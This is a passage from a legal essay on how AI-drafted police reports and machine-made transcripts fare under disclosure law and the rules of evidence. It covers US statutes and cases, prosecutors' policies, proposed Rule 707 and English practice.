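California's law began as a stricter bill sponsored by the California Public Defenders Association, whose director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth." An earlier text, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have made agencies keep every draft. Amendments in the Assembly cut this to the first draft and narrowed the audit trail, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). A version analyzed by a California State Assembly committee required the program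 itself to maintain the audit trail, but the enacted law makes the agency responsible. A department that buys a tool with poor logs therefore has to keep the record some other way.

Of the items in the sample log, California's minimum covers the recording used, the person who used the software, the first draft and the signed report. It omits the transcript, the software version, the officer's typed notes and the edits. The covered items are still enough to answer the most common question, whether a sentence came from the software or from someone at the police station.

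California's definition of AI covers tools that draft from in-car or body-worn camera recordings and tools that rework an officer's dictation. It arguably doesn't cover an officer who types a few facts into a public chatbot, and it might not cover a tool that drafts from a station interview-room recording. Utah's broader wording covers both. California's law also applies only to state and local agencies, so it excludes federal agents such as the immigration agent in Chicago who gave ChatGPT a sentence and some pictures.

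The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, though this does not make the draft secret. The rule prevents the software's words from being quoted at trial as if they were the officer's, which seems fair, since she may have rejected much of the draft.

A California police department that leaves Draft One on its default settings would break this law with its first AI-assisted report, because the software does not keep drafts unless someone turns retention on. A department that deletes drafts on the same schedule as its footage would also break the law if it deletes footage before reports.

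As of early December 2026, Utah and California appear to be the only states with laws of this kind in force, although lawyers elsewhere should check for newer ones. A year earlier, EFF had predicted that many more states would act. A follow-up bill in Utah, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required agencies to post their AI policies publicly. It passed the state Senate 28–0 but never became law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

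### What prosecutors accept

Prosecutors can change police practice faster than legislatures, because a department gains nothing from a report that nobody will use to file charges. The clearest example is the King County prosecutor's office, which refused to accept AI-drafted reports, in large part because the AI's draft isn't saved. Daniel Clark, who heads the office's main criminal division, set out the reasons in a memo dated September 25, 2024, which the Seattle technology news site GeekWire published in full.

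Clark describes an officer who learns on the stand that her report is wrong and blames the software, with no draft to show whether she is telling the truth. In Washington, officers certify reports under penalty of perjury, so the error can put her on the list of officers whose credibility problems prosecutors must disclose in later cases. Clark worries that the officer could not show that it was "an error of oversight, and not falsehood."

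EFF also argues that an officer who lied could blame the software, and that this would be hard to disprove without the draft.

Clark also complained that Draft One automatically classified audio as unintelligible and did not track its error rate or how many errors officers had fixed. He objected to public chatbots because officers must not give them confidential criminal-justice information. Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimize speculation and that officers review every report, which does not address the missing draft. Departments can now keep the draft by turning on the retention setting, but the complaint about error rates remains.

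Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, took a milder position in September 2026, urging police to "be cautious," Jones reported.

Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, has chosen to have officers disclose their use of AI. On November 10, 2026, Tom Van Dorn, the county attorney's liaison to the police, emailed agencies a disclosure template for officers to add to their narratives. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports on the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (Focal News, 2026) describes its contents. Van Dorn acknowledged that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges expected. The pressure came from Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner who released a drunk-driving suspect that month because he could not determine probable cause from the AI-generated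 report, according to *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026).

The template would have an officer state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity, that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI did not independently establish any of them. This fits an officer who wrote a report and asked a chatbot to tidy it, but not one who used Draft One, which writes the narrative from a transcript and can include remarks the officer never noticed. An officer who pasted the template under a Draft One report could be adding a false statement about how she wrote it.

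It would not satisfy Fenzel either. In a domestic-violence case from Gilbert, where police arrested a woman two days after Van Dorn's email, the officer had included Axon's standard acknowledgment. Fenzel threw out the felony because the narrative did not support it, and found probable cause for the misdemeanors. He still gave the evidence limited weight, because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. A saved first draft would supply the information that a standard paragraph cannot. An officer could then write, for example, that the software produced 420 words, that she changed 60 of them and added the paragraph about the knife, and that the draft is available.

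Other offices accept the reports on conditions. According to EFF, the Santa Clara County district attorney in California suggested that police disclose each use of Draft One, before Axon had finished building the feature. The Associated Press found in 2024 that prosecutors in Oklahoma City had advised caution in serious cases.

### Brady and Giglio

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they suppress evidence that favors the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) extended the rule to evidence that undermines the credibility of a prosecution witness. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the duty covers what the police know even if they never tell the prosecutor, so it also applies to drafts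 on a police server.

Suppose the clerk said that both men were "at it," and the officer deleted the remark from the first draft. Both the remark and its deletion support disclosure. The remark favors the man in gray, who may have been defending himself, and his lawyer could question the officer about the deletion.

The prosecution's best reply is that the defense already has the footage, which includes the clerk's words. Courts are reluctant to find suppression when the defense could have found the same information in material it held. But the footage does not show that the officer saw the sentence and removed it. Only the draft shows that, and it bears on her credibility, so *Giglio* is the better argument for getting a draft when the recording survives.

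The right to disclosure is much weaker before a guilty plea. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a defendant pleads guilty. Lower courts disagree about whether they must disclose evidence of innocence by then. The man in gray will probably be offered a plea deal within weeks, so unless his state's rules are more generous, he may have to decide whether to accept it without learning that a first draft existed.

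### The Jencks Act and Rule 16

In federal criminal trials, the Jencks Act lets the defense demand a government witness's earlier statements on the same subject after the witness testifies. The act covers a written statement that the witness made and "signed or otherwise adopted or approved," and a recording or transcription that captures her words almost verbatim at the time she spoke.

The signed report clearly qualifies. So does the body-camera recording of what the officer said at the shop, and the part of the machine transcript containing her words should too, if it is accurate enough to count as substantially verbatim. It is less clear whether the first draft qualifies, because she did not write it, and clicking "Insert" meant accepting it as a starting point, which falls short of approving it. The defense has a better argument for the sentences she left unchanged, but those are in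 the signed report anyway. The notes she typed for the software come closest to being a statement of her own, but Draft One does not store them.

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 applies earlier, at the defendant's request. It covers the defendant's own statements and documents material to preparing the defense, but exempts reports and internal documents that a government agent made while investigating the case. A prosecutor would argue that this exemption covers the first draft. The defense could answer that a vendor's software made the draft, not an agent. I know of no ruling on the point.

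The defense has a more direct route to part of the draft if the officer questioned the suspect. Rule 16 requires the government to disclose the portion of any written record containing the substance of what a defendant said in answer to questions from someone he knew was a government agent. The shield does not apply to that portion. If the first draft has the man in gray answering "Yeah" when the officer asked who pushed whom, his lawyer can ask for that passage even if the rest is shielded.

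Most AI-drafted reports end up in state courts, which have their own disclosure rules. New York's are among the broadest. They require prosecutors to disclose statements by people with relevant information, even without a request, and the statute specifically includes police officers' notes. A first draft of a report fits easily in the same category.

### Disclosure in England and Wales

The English duty starts earlier, with the police, because the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code of practice require investigators to record and retain any material that may be relevant and reveal it to prosecutors. Prosecutors must then disclose whatever might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defense.

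The code requires police to keep witness statements, including "draft versions where their content differs from the final version." If Hertfordshire's ADA invents a description of a woman and the officer deletes it, the force has to keep the draft because it differs from the final statement. After a conviction, police generally have to keep relevant material for at least six months, or until the defendant leaves custody if that is later. An English force that bought Draft One could not rely on its retention setting, which Axon offers only in the United States.

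The duty to keep relevant material should also cover prompts. An instruction to make a statement as upsetting as possible, like the one in *Gibson*, could undermine the prosecution's case, so a force that allows its officers to use Copilot needs a way to retrieve what they typed.

### When the draft no longer exists

The disclosure rules mostly apply to evidence that still exists. For lost evidence, the leading American case is *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Tucson police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, and testing the stains might have cleared Larry Youngblood, who was convicted of the assault. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the defendant shows that the police acted in bad faith. In 2000 a better DNA test proved that he was innocent.

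A defendant can show only that a lost first draft was potentially useful, because nobody kept a copy to prove that it contained anything helpful. He must therefore prove bad faith, which depends on whether the police knew of the draft's value as evidence when they lost it. An officer who closed a browser tab after finishing her report at the end of a shift would not have known that. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the Supreme Court required proof of bad faith even though police had destroyed a bag of cocaine while a defense request for it was pending.

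The Axon manager's remark about "disclosure headaches" is the strongest evidence of a purpose to avoid disclosure, but it shows the company's motive, and a defendant has to prove the motive of the police. He would need evidence about the police themselves, such as an email showing that a commander left draft retention off because defense lawyers had begun asking for drafts.

A defendant might instead argue that the police destroyed evidence they knew would help him. Under *California v. Trombetta* (1984), he would have to show that the evidence's value was apparent before it was destroyed and that he cannot get comparable evidence elsewhere. If the officer deleted the clerk's remark that both men were "at it," she knew its content, but the defendant can get the same remark from the video. The claim becomes serious if the footage is also gone, because the first draft might have held the only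 written record of the remark.

Some state courts have rejected *Youngblood* under their own constitutions. In 1999, Tennessee's Supreme Court told judges to weigh how negligent the police were, how important the evidence was and how strong the rest of the case is. Connecticut's Supreme Court had adopted a similar balancing test in 1995. California follows the federal rule, so a department that breaks SB 524 by losing a draft has not necessarily violated due process. The breach may help to show bad faith if the department knew about the duty and ignored it.

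English courts can stop a prosecution if lost evidence makes a fair trial impossible, even when nobody acted in bad faith, but they seldom do. In *Ebrahim* (2001), a case about missing CCTV footage, the court stressed that a trial can usually deal fairly with such a loss.

Asking for records early helps a defense lawyer more than arguing later. A letter in the first week should ask the police to preserve the footage, the transcript, any saved drafts, the officer's notes, the audit trails for the officer and the recording, and the Draft One settings on the date of the arrest. If draft retention was on, an administrator can export the draft in minutes. If it was off, the logged settings will at least show that the department either chose not to keep the draft or never checked the setting.

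### Is a first draft just rough notes?

Axon's word-processor comparison is the best argument for throwing drafts away. On this view, the officer takes responsibility for her final report, her false starts are private, and saving them would only give the defense corrections to quibble over. The argument has some legal support. In *Killian v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court saw no violation if agents had copied their notes into a finished document and then destroyed the notes in good faith, following their normal practice. Many federal courts still take that view of rough notes.

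But the law on notes is less settled than the comparison suggests. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled in *United States v. Ammar* (1983) that the government must keep agents' rough notes and draft reports so that a judge can decide whether the defense should have them. New York's discovery statute explicitly covers police notes. In those places, treating a first draft as a rough note is a reason to save it.

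The comparison is also mistaken because an officer's notes and an AI first draft are different kinds of document. The notes record what she saw, in her own words, before she had read anyone else's account. The draft was composed by someone else's software, and she read it before writing her own account. The notes are better evidence of what she remembered, but the draft is the only evidence of what influenced her. A draft she typed herself in a word processor is not very good evidence of either, since it shows one person rewriting her own sentences.

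Officers have a fair objection to keeping and disclosing drafts. If an officer corrected fifteen mistakes, a lawyer can use each correction to cast doubt on her honesty, and this will happen to some careful officers. But those corrections are also the best evidence that she read the draft. An officer who changed nothing has good reason to fear a saved draft much more.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to keeping and disclosing drafts. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a department that drafts 100 reports a week would store roughly 16 megabytes a year, less than a few minutes of the body-camera video it already keeps. The main expense is in prosecutors' offices, where someone has to read the drafts and send them out. Software can compare a draft with the signed report in a second and mark the differences, so a paralegal would have about a page to review per case.

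## Putting a machine transcript before a court

The man in gray turns down the plea deal and goes to trial. On the night of his arrest, he called his brother from the jail on a recorded line and said, "I didn't start it." The jail's software, which transcribes calls so that investigators can search them, wrote "I did start it." The prosecutor found that line with a keyword search and wants jurors to read the transcript on a screen as they listen to the call.

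Evidence law treats a recording and its transcript separately. Courts usually admit the recording with little difficulty. The rules for transcripts were developed for ones typed by people, and no appellate court appears to have ruled directly on a transcript produced by software alone.

### Getting the recording in

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough proof for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party says it is. Most states use a similar test. The officer can vouch for the body-camera clip from the shop, but nobody at the jail listened to the phone call, so the prosecutor has to rely on the inmate's account number, the brother's phone number and a witness who recognizes the voice. Under Rule 901(b)(5), that witness can be anyone who has heard the inmate speak, including the officer who arrested him.

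Rule 901(b)(9) also allows the jail's phone administrator to authenticate a recording by describing how the system records and stores calls and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, the rules have allowed a signed certificate in place of this testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers copied files, for which the certificate normally states that the hash values of the copy and the original match. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material.

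Voice cloning makes it riskier to authenticate a recording through a witness who recognizes the voice, because the witness can honestly mistake a fake voice for the real one. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the federal committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a draft Rule 901(c) for recordings that one party claims were fabricated with generative AI. That party would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with such a claim.

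Draft Rule 901(c) would not help the man in gray challenge his transcript, because he is complaining that the software made a mistake. The recording is genuine, and the prosecutor openly presents the text as software output.

Lawyers sometimes clean up a recording before playing it. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney warn that generative tools can add sound the microphone never captured (excerpted in Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in King County, Washington, excluded a cellphone video that the defense had enhanced with AI software, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. An AI-cleaned jail call could face the same objection, so whoever offers one should also offer the original file.

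### The original-recording rule

Rule 1002 requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to offer the original, although an exact copy is normally enough. A prosecutor therefore cannot give jurors the transcript of a jail call without also offering the audio.

In *United States v. Chavez* (2020), prosecutors introduced English transcripts of a conversation held largely in Spanish, without the recording itself. The federal appeals court in Denver held that this violated the best-evidence rule and reversed. The government had argued that jurors who spoke no Spanish would gain nothing from the audio, but a recording lets the other side check the transcript and also conveys pauses and tone of voice.

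Rule 1002 applies only to proof of what a recording contains. The officer heard the clerk speak, so the rule does not stop her from testifying to his words from memory, although the hearsay rule might. Only the two brothers could testify from memory about what was said on the jail call.

Rule 1004 makes an exception if the original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the substitute lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. If the jail's system deletes calls after 90 days and keeps the transcripts, the prosecutor could offer the text alone. That would be worst for the man in gray, since nobody could play the call to find out whether he said "did" or "didn't." His lawyer should ask the jail in the first week to preserve the audio.

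### Reading along with the recording

For decades, courts have let jurors read a transcript while a recording plays, but only as a listening aid. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in effect since December 2024, keeps illustrative aids out of the jury room during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The rule seems to cover transcripts used this way, although under the older case law judges often let jurors take transcripts into the jury room.

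The judge should tell jurors how to use a machine transcript. The instruction might read: "The recording is the evidence. Software produced the words on the screen, and some of them may be wrong. If you hear something different from what you read, go by what you hear."

The parties may disagree about the words on a recording. In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee ranked the ways to handle such disputes. Ideally, the two sides agree on a transcript. Failing that, the person who made it verifies it, and the judge checks it against the tape and removes unreliable passages. The least favored option is to give jurors both sides' versions. The trial judge in *Robinson* had let jurors use the government's transcript of a largely inaudible tape, which the appeals court held was an error. In *United States v. Onori* (1976), the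 appeals court for Texas and its neighbors was more willing to allow rival transcripts. It held that a judge need not decide which version is right if each side can present its own and the jurors know that they are to decide.

The second method doesn't work for a machine transcript, because no human transcriber can swear to its accuracy. The prosecutor needs someone, usually a paralegal or an investigator, to listen to the whole call, correct the text and testify that the corrected transcript is accurate. Ideally, that person doesn't know what the prosecution hopes to hear. The witness should keep the machine's version, since the defense will want to know what changed. If correcting "did" to "didn't" removes the prosecutor's most useful line before trial, the defense is entitled to ask why police relied on it earlier.

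Agreeing to a transcript takes little effort and works well when the audio is clear. But defense lawyers who agree without listening to the recording take a risk, because they will find it hard to dispute the transcript's wording later.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

Experiments on indistinct audio suggest that jurors often can't hear a recording independently of the transcript in front of them, although the limiting instruction depends on their doing so.

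Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has done much of this work. One study used an emergency call that David Bain made in New Zealand in 1994, after five members of his family were killed. Years later, a detective working on the case heard the words "I shot the prick" in a breathy, barely audible stretch of the call. Fraser and two colleagues (2011) played the call to listeners several times, adding information about the case and suggesting wordings between plays, and asked each time what they heard. Hardly anyone came up with the phrase unprompted. Many heard it after the researchers suggested it, and the impression tended to persist when they learned of contrary evidence.

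New Zealand's Supreme Court had already kept the disputed sounds from the jury in 2009 because nobody could reliably show that they were words. Bain was acquitted at his retrial that year.

In a second study, Fraser and Bruce Stevenson (2014) used a covert recording from an Australian murder case. The police transcript contained the phrase "at the start we made a pact," which phonetic analysis did not support. Listeners tended to hear the phrase when they had the transcript but did not arrive at it without one. Even a brief look at the wrong words affected what listeners heard, as did knowing what the case was about.

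The experiments used police transcripts of very poor recordings, so they don't show how strongly a machine transcript would affect people listening to clear speech. With clear audio, most jurors would probably notice if the screen showed the wrong word. The jail call's audio quality falls between the two. On a compressed phone line, "did" and "didn't" can sound almost identical, and a juror who has just read one is unlikely to notice that the speaker said the other.

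Software also tends to guess at words where a careful human transcriber would leave a gap, as it did in most of the unintelligible passages in the Harrington study. Each guess can influence what later readers, including the prosecutor, the defense lawyer and the judge, hear in the recording. Fraser argues that a judge cannot reliably check a disputed transcript by the method *Robinson* recommends, listening to the recording while reading along.

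Hearing a recording many times does not make a listener much better at transcribing it. Australian courts have allowed detectives to testify to the contents of a covert recording as "ad hoc experts," on the theory that they gained expertise by playing it many times. But if a detective started with a mistaken idea of what was said, repeated listening may only reinforce it.

Debbie Loakes, a phonetician who works with Fraser, tested whether speech recognizers could determine what people say on such recordings. In a 2022 study, commercial systems transcribed a good recording well but recognized few or no words in a poor one that resembled covert police audio. Loakes repeated the test with newer systems in 2024. The best of them, OpenAI's Whisper, correctly transcribed about half of the speech on the poor recording. Results differed between WAV and MP3 files. Two months later, the same service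 transcribed more of the recording but also got more of it wrong.

Those systems are now several generations old, and the best 2026 models did much better on British body-camera footage. However, the test excluded unintelligible speech, which is the kind parties dispute.

The findings support some inexpensive precautions. Jurors can hear the disputed passage two or three times before they see any text, and the judge can do the same when ruling on the transcript. If the sides still disagree, a transcriber who knows nothing about the case can write a version without seeing either side's. Giving jurors both sides' transcripts is a weaker remedy than it seems, because they may assume that one of them is correct.

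Feigenson and Carney predict that judges will often allow AI-made charts and animations as illustrative aids, because the test for an aid depends on the output, not on how it was made. A lawyer could make the same argument for a transcript. The priming research is a reason to resist it, since a wrong chart is easier to set aside than a wrong word that a transcript has led the listener to hear.

### Authentic and accurate

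A certificate under Rule 902(13) can truthfully state that the jail's software produced this text from this call on this date. The transcript is authentic because it is what the prosecutor claims it is, the software's output. Its accuracy is a separate question, and the certificate doesn't help the judge decide whether the man said "did" or "didn't."

Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between an accurate system and an accurate transcript by referring to a system that "produces an accurate result." That wording works for a clock or a phone log, which is normally either right or broken. Speech software gets some words wrong even when it is working perfectly. At about 95% word accuracy, it makes about 100 mistakes in a 2,000-word call, and an engineer could still honestly describe the system as accurate.

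*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's proposal to repeal the provision because, he argues, accuracy does not belong among the authentication rules. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, agreed that the text conflates authentication with reliability, but advised against repeal because it could disrupt the authentication of simpler machine records.

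Furman makes clear that when an AI output does the work of an expert, a Rule 902(13) certificate does not establish that the output is reliable, and the opponent can still object on that ground. For now, the lawyer for the man in gray could also rely on Rule 403, under which a judge may exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. That argument is strong when the recording is available and a human could have transcribed the call in an hour.

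### When a transcript is expert evidence

Rule 702 covers testimony based on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Typing out clear English takes no specialized knowledge, so courts do not treat an ordinary transcriber as an expert. A phonetician who works out the words in a muffled passage is an expert, and courts usually treat a translator of foreign speech as one too. If an expert uses software to reach a conclusion, the judge can examine the software under Rule 702 along with the rest of the method.

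The difficulty arises when nobody testifies as an expert. An investigator who clicked "transcribe" can testify to what the software produced without knowing how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by Jeffrey Bellin, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt, who thinks existing rules can handle AI forgeries and experts' use of AI but leave a gap when lay witnesses relay what an AI system concluded. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

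A judge who applied Rule 702 to speech software would face the problem that nobody can fully explain why a recognizer chose one word over another. Feigenson and Carney argue that good independent testing can make up for this. They borrow a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, between a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe and one that has already completed 100 flights.

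Speech recognition is easier to test than most AI because people can agree on what was said in clear audio and use that to calculate a word error rate. When a recording is indistinct, nobody knows what the speakers said, so nobody can score the software's transcript of it. An expert would have to test the system on recordings of similar quality whose words are known, as Loakes did.

Lawyers can also check whether the output is repeatable. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness in a New York trust dispute had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation. The judge asked Copilot the same question on more than one computer and got slightly different figures each time. He ruled that a party must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it. A defense lawyer could run the jail call through the same software several times,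 in different file formats. If "did" becomes "didn't" in one of the runs, the line the prosecutor relies on is weak evidence of what was said.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee spent three years on the gap Bellin describes and proposed a new Rule 707. The draft, published for comment in August 2025 and reproduced in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments."

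The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. According to Furman, 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it. The main complaint was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In AAJ (2026), the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, warned that it would cover video recordings and other evidence that courts admit every day. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert.

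Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had advised the committee, replied that the existing rules already permit this. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that she suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions."

People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that parties were unlikely to risk offering AI output without an expert. The Justice Department told the committee it would rather have no Rule 707, since judges can already demand an expert when they need one. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships.

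In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One required an expert to show the judge that the evidence was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which normally required an expert before the judge but let the judge rely "in exceptional circumstances" on other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. It also required reasonable notice to the other side, dropped the exemption for simple instruments, and replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence," defined in words taken from a 2020 federal statute.

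The accompanying note would have judges consider warning jurors that machine evidence is subject to error, and it recognizes that a program, unlike an expert, cannot be cross-examined. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group allied with corporate defendants, raised the same point in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether AI evidence that the judge admits can be meaningfully tested at trial if there is no expert to question.

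The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it with technologists and trial lawyers at a meeting scheduled for October 15, 2026.

That meeting does not appear to have revived the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes AI rulemaking as stuck while lawyers and judges protest, and no new version appears to have gone out for comment. Even if the committee changes course, a new rule would be years away. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A draft published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Lawyers with a machine transcript in a trial next year will have to argue from the existing rules.

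States can act sooner, and the federal redraft may still persuade a state judge who has nothing else to go on.

### Whether the redraft would reach a transcript

The committee's discussion of Rule 707 never mentions transcripts. Whether the redraft would cover one depends on two conditions.

The first requirement is that the text be a product of artificial intelligence, meaning a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." A speech recognizer predicts the words that best fit the sound, so it probably qualifies, though a prosecutor could argue that a transcript does not influence any environment.

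The second condition, which matters more, is that the evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. Whether the evidence meets this condition depends on what the software did.

| What the prosecutor offers | Who would otherwise do it | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen while a clear call plays | A typist | Probably not; the recording is the evidence |
| Transcript of a clear English call whose audio is gone | Anyone who listened to it | Doubtful, because listening takes no expertise |
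| Words the software found in a muffled passage | A phonetician | Arguably yes |
| English text of a call in Spanish | A translator | Very likely |
| A speaker label offered to prove who spoke | Someone who knows the voice, or a voice-comparison expert | Unclear |

The second row exposes a weakness in the redraft, which might not cover a transcript whose audio is gone because a layperson could have done the work. Jurors are least able to check that kind of transcript. The man in gray's lawyer would answer that software does not listen as a layperson does, because a person who couldn't hear whether he said "did" or "didn't" would probably say so.

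Owens's distinction between copying and analyzing doesn't settle the matter either, because a transcript looks like a copy of the call but the software has to infer the words.

If the redraft did apply, the defense could draw useful questions from its note. The judge would ask whether the system's training data represented people like the speaker, which matters for a man who speaks African American English. The judge would also ask whether anyone had validated the system on comparable audio, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators could get access to it. The published record on Draft One would not answer most of these questions well. A lawyer can already ask them at a hearing under the existing rules.

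### Machine translation

Suppose the man in gray had spoken to his brother in Spanish. Most jurors would have to rely on an English translation because they could not check it by listening to the recording. Courts generally admit the translation itself as evidence, along with the recording. If the parties dispute the translation, each can offer its own version and a witness to support it.

Judges normally instruct jurors who understand the original language to accept the translation in evidence, even if they hear something different. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a prosecutor's removal of two potential Spanish-speaking jurors. The prosecutor had doubted that they would defer to the official interpreter. The instruction makes sense when a qualified person has sworn to the translation, but with a machine's translation, it would require the only jurors able to spot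 an error to ignore it.

Rule 604 requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear to give a true translation. Software can't take an oath, so a person has to vouch for its work. That person needs to know both languages and should translate from the audio. If they work from the machine's Spanish transcript instead, its errors will carry over into a fluent English translation.

In the best-known American ruling on machine translation, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English for permission to search his car. Officers found about 14 pounds of drugs. The translated question used the Spanish verb *buscar*, which made it closer to "Can I find the car?" Two professional interpreters reviewed the encounter. The judge ruled that the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to, and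 suppressed the drugs.

The body camera made that ruling possible because it recorded the exact Spanish the software produced. An officer who uses a translation app without recording its output can give the court only her account of what the driver seemed to agree to. Translation software has improved greatly since 2018, but its mistakes are now more fluent, which makes them harder for an officer to notice. When an AI-drafted report covers a conversation in English and Spanish, the reader sees only the English, so a lawyer should have an interpreter check every important translated quotation against the footage.

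### The presumption in England and Wales

English courts also treat the recording of a police interview as the evidence and the transcript as a convenience, which the two sides usually agree on before trial. They have been more trusting of machines, presuming that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the prosecution to show that a computer was operating properly before using its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The common-law presumption that computers work properly then applied again, so the defendant, who rarely has access to the system, must first raise evidence of a fault.

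The Post Office scandal showed the danger of convicting people on computer evidence they cannot easily challenge. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on the basis of apparent shortfalls in Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to have serious faults. Defendants struggled to prove the faults because the Post Office and its supplier held the records. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute.

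The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates. This would exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A body-camera recording would then remain under the old presumption, while a machine transcript of it would arguably fall under any new rule. Anyone relying on the presumption should first check what followed from the call for evidence.

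Even under the present law, the presumption supports only an inference that the transcription software was working properly. Speech recognizers get words wrong even when they work properly, so an English defense lawyer can accept that inference and still require the prosecution to play the recording.

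## Using the report at trial and questioning the officer

Jurors at the man in gray's trial probably won't be given the officer's report, because the prosecutor normally has to call her to testify instead. In some situations, though, a lawyer may read part of it aloud.

Most of the difficulties come from one sentence in the report, "The suspect admitted that he pushed the victim." At the shop, the officer asked the man in gray, "So you pushed him?" and the camera recorded somebody answering "Yeah." The software attributed the answer to the man in gray, the language model turned it into an admission, and the officer signed the report that night. A year later she remembers the two men and the clerk pointing, but no admission. A defendant's own words are not hearsay when the prosecution offers them, so only the report that repeats them raises a hearsay problem.

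### Refreshing the officer's memory

When a witness's memory fails, a lawyer may show her a document, take it back and ask whether she now remembers. The document doesn't have to be accurate or written by her. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1946 that even a statement known to be false can revive a memory. In *Baker v. State* (1977), a Maryland appeals court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had stopped the defense from refreshing one officer's memory with another officer's report. An AI-drafted report therefore works for this purpose as well as a handwritten one.

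Under Federal Rule of Evidence 612, if the officer reads a document on the stand to refresh her memory, the defense may inspect it, question her about it and introduce the parts that relate to her testimony. If she read it for that purpose before testifying, the judge decides whether justice requires giving the defense the same rights. The defense should ask for everything she read, including the transcript and any saved first draft. If the prosecution refuses to produce a document the rule requires it to, the judge must strike her testimony or, if justice requires, declare a mistrial.

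Refreshing the officer's recollection is proper only if she then testifies from memory. After reading the sentence, she may honestly believe she remembers the admission when she only remembers the draft. The defense can test this by asking for details that are not in the draft, such as where the man was standing when he answered and what he did next.

### Reading the sentence to the jury

If the memory doesn't come back, the prosecutor can try to read the sentence aloud as a recorded recollection. Under Rule 803(5), the record must concern something the witness once knew but can no longer recall well enough to testify about fully. She must have "made or adopted" it while the matter was fresh in her memory, and it must accurately reflect what she knew.

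Congress added the words about adoption when it enacted the rules in the 1970s. A Senate committee explained that a witness adopts someone else's record by examining it and finding it accurate. The officer signed the report the same night, so the prosecutor can easily show adoption.

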